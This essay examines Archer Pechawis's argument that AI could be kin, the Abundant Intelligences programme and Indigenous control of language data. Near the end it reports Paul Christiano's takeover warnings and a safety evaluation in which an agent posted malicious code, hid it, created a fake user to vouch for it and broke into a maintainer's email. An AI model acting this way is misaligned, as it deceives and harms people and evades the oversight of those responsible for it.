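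Pechawis's documented connection with AbTeC is mainly through the exhibitions that preceded it. He and Lewis next appeared together in *Coded Territories*, where Loft and Swanson placed their chapters one after the other. Lewis's chapter, "A Better Dance and Better Prayers", concerns what he calls the "future imaginary", the images and stories people draw on when they picture the future. He wants Indigenous people to have a place in that future and to help make the systems it will run on. Four years later, he and Pechawis co-wrote "Making Kin with the Machines" with the scholar Noelani Arista and the artist Suzanne Kite.

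### Abundant Intelligences

Lewis now co-directs Abundant Intelligences with Hēmi Whaanga, a linguist at Massey University in New Zealand. The programme runs from March 2023 to February 2029 on a Canadian government grant of more than $22 million, according to SSHRC's *Indigenous-Led AI*. It began with 37 co-investigators and collaborators. Abundant Intelligences later gave the number as 48, at 13 universities and research institutes and 8 community organisations.

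The programme's argument is close to that of "Indigenism", which called for technology to start from an Indigenous world view. In *Abundant intelligences*, Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) write that AI has an "epistemology problem" rather than an ethics problem. They mean that its failings, including bias against people who are not white, male or Western, come partly from a narrow idea of what counts as knowledge and intelligence.

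Lewis and colleagues take as an example a well-known definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who describe intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in many environments. They object that this definition makes intelligence the property of a single, self-contained individual. They think it also depends on the existing relationships the individual enters, with a community, its culture and the natural world. They chose the word "abundant" to suggest leaving more for future generations than one takes, sharing with other beings and giving something back to them.

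Legg and Hutter could reply that they set out to measure ability, not to judge which goals are worth having. A machine might be extremely good at emptying a lake of fish, and calling it unintelligent would only obscure the danger. But the criticism still applies to research priorities, because engineers who measure success by the goals a system achieves can easily neglect obligations left out of those goals, such as those to the people who will need the lake later.

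The programme has three lines of work. "Integrations" combines Indigenous knowledge with AI researchers' methods, "Imaginaries" produces speculative designs for future systems, and "Intelligences" applies Indigenous ideas to technical problems. All three continue throughout the programme, but each is emphasised for two years. In December 2026 the programme is in its fourth year, the second of two devoted mainly to imagining and designing. By the end, it is supposed to have produced design guidelines and working prototypes, and trained more Indigenous people to build AI.

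Local groups called pods do the work with nearby communities. The founding pods are in Alberta, Hawaiʻi and New Zealand, and a newer one in Toronto includes York University, where Pechawis teaches, and OCAD University. His own part is unclear because Montalvo Arts Center's listing of his membership names no project, and York University's *How York U is using technology to protect Indigenous languages* describes the Toronto pod without mentioning him.

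The article does describe the work of another member at York, Andrew McConnell, an Anishinaabe educator from Nipissing First Nation. McConnell gave a custom chatbot only scholarly writing by Indigenous people and told it not to answer when it lacked enough information. The chatbot worked, but he stopped there because he had not asked the scholars for permission to use their writing. Pechawis had shown Harriet Nahanee's family the same courtesy. McConnell now wants an Indigenous council to decide on the next steps, and is considering whether the computers should be on a reserve.

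He also tried talking to ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot in Anishinaabemowin, the Anishinaabe language, and found their accuracy significantly limited. He blames an "Anglo colonial" linguistic model and a lack of training on a good dictionary and grammar. Developers could fix the training problem with better data while keeping their present idea of intelligence, and newer models may already do better. More data would not settle who owns the recordings and dictionaries, or who may refuse to hand them over. McConnell's team wants the Indigenous community to keep control of both the data and the hardware.

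## His argument that AI systems could be kin

*Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), by Lewis, Arista and colleagues, is a reply to "Resisting Reduction", a 2017 manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. The four authors agreed with Ito that everything is interconnected, but objected that he still put human flourishing first. They proposed a wider "circle of relationships" that would include machines, from robot dogs to artificial intelligences. Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian, Pechawis, and Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist, each wrote a section from their own people's traditions. Lewis recalls that Arista approached him about a competition for replies to Ito, and that they then "pulled Archer into that conversation". He says this in The Good Robot's podcast interview *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI* (2022). The essay was one of the winners, according to NYU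 ITP, New York University's art and technology programme. MIT Press reprinted it as the first chapter of *Against Reduction* (2021), by Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues.

In his section, Pechawis writes as a nēhiyaw, a Plains Cree person, but speaks only for himself. He says his grasp of nēhiyaw nisitohtamowin, or Cree understanding, which he glosses as "doing something with what you know", is imperfect and that he relied heavily on Keith Goulet, a knowledge and language keeper. He assumes strong AI, by which he means machines capable of consciousness, and imagines them mixing with people through avatars. Nobody has shown that any present system is conscious, so parts of his argument don't yet apply to anything.

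### From Cree grammar to kinship

Pechawis's argument starts with the grammar of nēhiyawēwin, the Plains Cree language, which divides everything into animate and inanimate. The division works rather like gender in French, since a noun's class determines its plural ending and the form of its verb. The animate class only loosely matches what an English speaker would call living. For example, raspberries are animate but strawberries are not. Pechawis's own example is a record player, which is animate, although a record, a radio and a television set are inanimate. The classes are also flexible, because certain toys become animate while a child is playing with them. He adds that neither class is better than the other.

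Pechawis next claims that all things, animate or inanimate, have a place in wahkohtowin, the Cree word for kinship within and beyond the family, the state of being related to others. If everything has a place there, so does AI, whether Cree grammar treats it as animate or inanimate. He therefore doesn't need to argue that AI is animate, and he doesn't. The record player example still supports his argument in a smaller way, because it shows that Cree speakers have fitted new machines into their language before, presumably without first settling whether those machines could think.

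Pechawis then asked other people, including Goulet, whom he telephoned in May 2018. Goulet went straight to how one would address an AI. A younger one would be *nisîmis*, "my younger brother or sister", and an older sister would be *nimis*. There would be uncles and aunts too. These terms depend on relative age, so somebody would have to decide how old an AI is. A system released last spring is younger than everyone who uses it, even though it was trained on more text than any of them has read.

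Pechawis also asked whether Goulet would accept an AI into his own circle. Goulet said "yes, but with a proviso". He compared a baby giraffe with his baby grandchild and said he, like most people, would treat them differently. He also expected many Cree people to refuse outright, and Pechawis agrees that they probably would. Pechawis concludes that acceptance depends on several things, including how human, or perhaps how natural, an AI seems.

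Pechawis says that once AI is accepted, even conditionally, the next logical step is to include it in Cree cultural processes. This is the weakest part of his argument. Goulet's giraffe may be a relation, but that doesn't mean anyone should include it in a ceremony. Pechawis more or less concedes this later, when he says that an invitation to sacred ceremonies might depend on the AI and on the people hosting it.

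### What people would owe an AI

If everything is kin, calling AI kin is not enough to determine how people should treat it. A river and a record player would also be kin, and people owe them different things. The duties have to come from the particular relationship, and Pechawis says little about what a relationship with AI would involve.

In the rest of the essay, Lewis and colleagues argue that people should treat machines respectfully and reciprocally, not as "mere tools, or worse, slaves". They quote the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who thought respect for other forms of life required self-discipline and agreements that suit both parties. Kite describes the *huŋká*, a Lakota ceremony for making relatives, in which a person who wants the relationship must provide presents and a feast. So becoming kin requires giving something, and there is a right way to do it. This gives some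 guidance, but it doesn't settle whether an engineer may switch an AI off, run ten thousand copies of it, or retrain it until it stops objecting to its work.

Lewis gives the best defence of leaving such questions open. He told The Good Robot that relations with non-humans vary between peoples and depend on protocol. People have to know who may speak to a being, how, and what stories their community has about earlier conversations with it. He quotes Kite as saying that, according to her people, all stones can speak but only some will speak to you. Other traditions don't count stones as relations. On this view, calling something kin obliges people to work out how to behave towards it, starting with Goulet's proviso. This is a reasonable position, but it leaves most of that work to others.

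Pechawis and Kite also disagree about where to start, although the essay doesn't mention this. Pechawis is mainly interested in machines that become self-aware. He asks, without answering, whether such a machine would automatically gain a spirit, whether simpler AI already has one, as many objects do, and whether AIs would share the human spirit world or have their own. Kite thinks it doesn't matter which entities are intelligent enough to deserve a relationship. In the Lakota cosmology she describes, humans cannot create spirits, and stones are ancestors. Since people make computers from minerals, a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines.

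Anyone who accepts Kite's version already has a reason to ask where the cobalt in a server came from, whether or not the server will ever be conscious. Most of the duties in Pechawis's version would apply only to a machine that may never exist.

### The charge of exploitation

Early in 2018, Pechawis and his wife gave a dinner party for mostly Native friends from several nations, and he raised the idea of accepting AIs as kin. He was surprised that most of the guests opposed it, and more surprised by how vehement some of them were. One guest later explained their caution by email, saying that AI had already developed as "exploitative, capitalist technology".

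Pechawis calls these worries valid and well-grounded, but he believes nēhiyaw nisitohtamowin "tells us these machines are our kin", and that the job is to imagine relationships "based not on fear but on love".

This argument doesn't answer the email, because the guest objected to how companies make and use AI, and Pechawis replied with a claim about what AI is. They could both be right. A child born into a criminal family is still a relative, and its relatives still have to deal with the family. Love may make matters worse while a company owns the machine, because a customer who feels affection for a chatbot will find it harder to stop paying for it. Kite's point about the mines would have been a better reply. If kinship covers everything that goes into a machine, it is a reason to object to exploitation, and loyalty to their other relations could lead people to refuse to build an AI.

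The guest's objection has become more common since. In *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity*, the Anishinaabe columnist Niigaan Sinclair (2026) calls AI "basically theft" because it uses people's ideas and creations without their consent. He was writing about systems that produce essays and images from other people's work, which hardly existed when Pechawis gave his dinner party. Others avoid the question of kinship by treating AI as equipment. In *How AI can help Indigenous language revitalization* (Maracle, 2024), Michael Running Wolf, a Lakota, Cheyenne and Blackfeet engineer who used to work on Amazon's Alexa, says AI would be "like a pencil", useful but unable to save a language. He can use AI and still insist that communities own their data, without needing to love it.

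Another objection is about who gets to decide. Pechawis speaks only for himself, but he wants to open "our" circle. The scholar Kim TallBear has criticised the use of DNA tests to settle who belongs to a tribe. Klumbytė (2022), in *Algorithmic Kinning*, summarises TallBear's view that belonging also involves adoption, ties to land and political authority. Klumbytė then asks who makes kin when algorithms already sort people by likeness. Neither discusses Pechawis, but the point applies to him. If a people decides who its relatives are, then the guests' refusal is more than a difference of opinion, and he can't overrule it even if he understands wahkohtowin better than they do.

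Published responses to the essay have been friendlier, and the sharpest criticism of Pechawis's section is still the one he printed in it. Lewis and Kite gave a keynote on the essay in Montreal in August 2019, which MUTEK's *Making Kin with the Machines* (2020) presents as a new approach to bias in AI. In her 2021 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Fancy urges everyone to read the full essay. She reports the dinner guests' reservations only as a question of how human or natural AI seems, and leaves out the email. TallBear and the journalist Trina Roache discussed a closely related question, whether the digital can be made relational, on the current-affairs podcast MEDIA INDIGENA (2022). Pechawis has also discussed performance art, AI and protocols in an episode of InDigital Insights, a webcast series with Indigenous artists.

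### The horse's warning

In Pechawis's 2001 story, a horse describes how people will lose their real relations and foretells that they will come to believe machines are their kin. Pechawis meant this belief as a bad sign. In 2018, without mentioning the horse, he holds the belief himself.

The two texts may differ because they are about different machines. The horse predicts that machines will give people no loyalty or love. That is certainly true of a truck, but a conscious AI might be capable of both. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Pechawis now includes everything in the circle, even trucks.

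The horse complains that people take up with machines and abandon the horses. Pechawis's 2018 proposal adds AI to the circle of kin without removing anyone, so a person could accept it and keep every obligation to animals. The two positions are compatible in principle, though the horse would have reason to be suspicious, since people in its story don't manage to keep both horses and machines. By 2014, Pechawis had already stopped reading the horse's speech as a warning against technology.

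The prediction about loyalty is harder to reconcile with the essay. Pechawis asks people to imagine loving relationships with machines. The kinship he describes is reciprocal, but he gives no reason to think the machines would love people back. A company can also change an AI's character with an update or withdraw it from sale, which limits what the AI can promise anyone.

### What he fears from AI

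Pechawis calls AI kin, but he doesn't trust it for that reason alone. He complains that people discuss AIs as though they would all be alike, when a military system that runs autonomous weapons would differ profoundly from one that oversees the American electrical grid. Each would also reflect its builders' cultural values, which he, as an Indigenous person, considers the most important issue.

He says he worries about anonymous hyper-intelligences that work for governments and corporations. They would carry out social, economic and military plans based on the values that fostered genocide against Indigenous peoples and brought the world close to environmental collapse, and would repeat their creators' mistakes with greater consequences and "even less public accountability". He is not worried about "rogue hyper-intelligences going Skynet", a reference to the computer network that tries to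 exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

Pechawis dismissed the idea of a machine revolt, but some serious people now worry about one. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be as unable to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. Christiano puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

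His reasoning begins with training, in which developers reward an AI for getting a high score, which is not the same as rewarding it for wanting what they want. Christiano's example, as Field relates it, comes from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, it hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the code. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

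Pechawis and Christiano both fear powerful systems that nobody can hold to account. In Pechawis's future, the problem is the owners, whose wishes the AI carries out, while in Christiano's the owners have lost control as well. Christiano describes an AI takeover as the end of "human sovereignty and self-determination". Indigenous people in Canada have spent generations trying to recover both from human governments, so it makes sense that Pechawis worried first about the people who control AI. A takeover would still be a further disaster for Indigenous people, since Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

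The difference matters most in deciding what to do. If engineers learned to make AI reliably carry out its owners' intentions, Christiano could worry much less, but Pechawis would have more to fear, because a government with bad values could reliably use AI to act on them. If engineers never learn to do this, no one can reliably give an AI good values, including Cree values, so Pechawis's remedies depend on solving the problem he dismissed.

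### Indigenous-built AI

His first remedy is for Indigenous people to develop AI themselves. They would create programming languages grounded in nēhiyaw nisitohtamowin or in another people's way of thinking, and Indigenous values would inform every programming choice. He calls this an "indigenized development environment", or IDE, a play on "integrated development environment", the software in which programmers write code.

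New programming languages would probably do the least good. A modern AI system learns most of its behaviour from the text its developers give it and the answers they reward. If a team rewrote the training program in a language designed by Cree speakers but used the same data, they would get much the same AI. The remedy makes more sense if "programming choices" includes choosing the data, deciding what to reward and deciding whether to build the system at all.

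Pechawis sees a different limit in the size of the Indigenous population. Indigenous people are about 5 percent of the population in Canada and 2 percent in the United States, so even in the best case they would produce only a tiny fraction of the world's AI. He is right about the fraction, but the main reason for it is money. A few companies, which employ a tiny share of any country's population, build the most powerful systems because they can pay for the computers.

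*BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) adapted language models to Māori and to Chichewa, a language of Malawi. The adapted models outperformed a general model about seven times as large. The team worked at Microsoft, so this was not Indigenous development in Pechawis's sense, but the result suggests that a community wouldn't need to compete with the largest companies to make something useful in its own language.

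An Indigenous-led project in Alberta comes closer to his idea. According to Edify (2025), an Edmonton magazine, its founder, Shani Gwin, was tired of friends texting her to ask whether something they had said was offensive. She imagined a "little helper" that would answer them for her. The tool, wâsikan kisewâtisiwin, helps people notice anti-Indigenous bias in their writing. An Elders Circle guides the project and recommended a ceremony to ask the ancestors for direction. Gwin told Edify that the ancestors agreed to let the team keep teaching the model "about who we are", but slowly, cautiously and with elders. The team asks permission to use material instead of scraping it from the web.

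This closely resembles Pechawis's proposal, including the part spirits play in it. But Pechawis imagined offering a curious AI a way into the culture. Gwin's model is a writing assistant, not a conscious being, and she is deciding how much of the culture to share with it. She told Calgary Journal (2026) that the goal is "never to give away all of our knowledge for free".

### Teaching an AI Cree

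Pechawis's second remedy is to influence the AI that other people make, because Indigenous developers could make so little of the world's AI themselves. Some self-aware AIs might be curious about humans, and Cree people could teach them. He writes that learning Indigenous languages would be "a trivial matter for an advanced AI", and that the languages are the key to the cultures. Sharing nēhiyaw nisitohtamowin with an AI would be much simpler once it was fluent.

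Learning Plains Cree has not been trivial so far. One long word can express what takes a sentence in English, so a learner meets a great many forms of each verb. There is also little text to learn from. In *Cree Corpus*, Teodorescu, Matalski and colleagues (2022) knew of no existing collection of Plains Cree text that was both available and ready to use, so they began making one.

Tests on other Indigenous languages had similar results. In *Measuring Linguistic Competence of LLMs on Indigenous Languages of the Americas*, Vasselli, Mp and colleagues (2026) tested models from five families, including GPT and Gemini, on 13 languages such as Guarani and Nahuatl. They asked the models to identify each language, use it to fill gaps in Spanish sentences, and classify points of grammar. Many combinations of model and language scored close to chance, though a few did consistently better.

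Translation models are improving faster at understanding languages than at producing them. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built translation systems at Meta for 1,600 languages and about doubled the number that models understand well, to more than 400. They found that ordinary models could often interpret a small language but produced text that hardly resembled it.

The Microsoft team's work on Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, raises a more awkward problem for Pechawis. There was too little text to train a model directly, so Zamir and colleagues built a system that translated a question into English, passed it to a model that worked mainly in English, and translated the answer back into Inuktitut. This raised accuracy by about 14 percent over asking in Inuktitut directly, which is valuable to someone who needs an answer. But the model never has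 to work in Inuktitut, so if a language is the key to a culture, the model can answer Inuktitut speakers' questions without gaining that access to their culture.

Pechawis was writing about a future AI, so today's failures don't refute him. The newest models probably already do better than the ones in these studies, and a conscious machine might learn as he did, in an evening class with a patient grandmother. The main shortage is of material and teachers, so learning depends on speakers' consent, however intelligent the machine is. *Developing multilingual speech synthesis system for Ojibwe, Mi'kmaq, and Maliseet* (2025) describes one respectful way to get it. Speakers, most of them elderly, recorded themselves at home, at their own pace and with full control of the process. Maliseet has only about 790 speakers, so any machine learning the language would depend heavily on each of them.

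CBC's *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026) reports that AI-made dictionaries and elders' "teachings" are circulating online and may harm efforts to revive the languages they imitate. Learners may have no fluent speaker nearby to point out the mistakes.

Even perfect fluency in Cree might not have the effect Pechawis hopes for. Missionaries in western Canada learned Cree well enough to translate the Bible, and they used the language to persuade people to give up Cree ceremonies. A mining company could likewise use a fluent AI to argue in Cree for a mine. Pechawis defines nisitohtamowin as doing something with what you know, but the company would decide what the AI did with its Cree.
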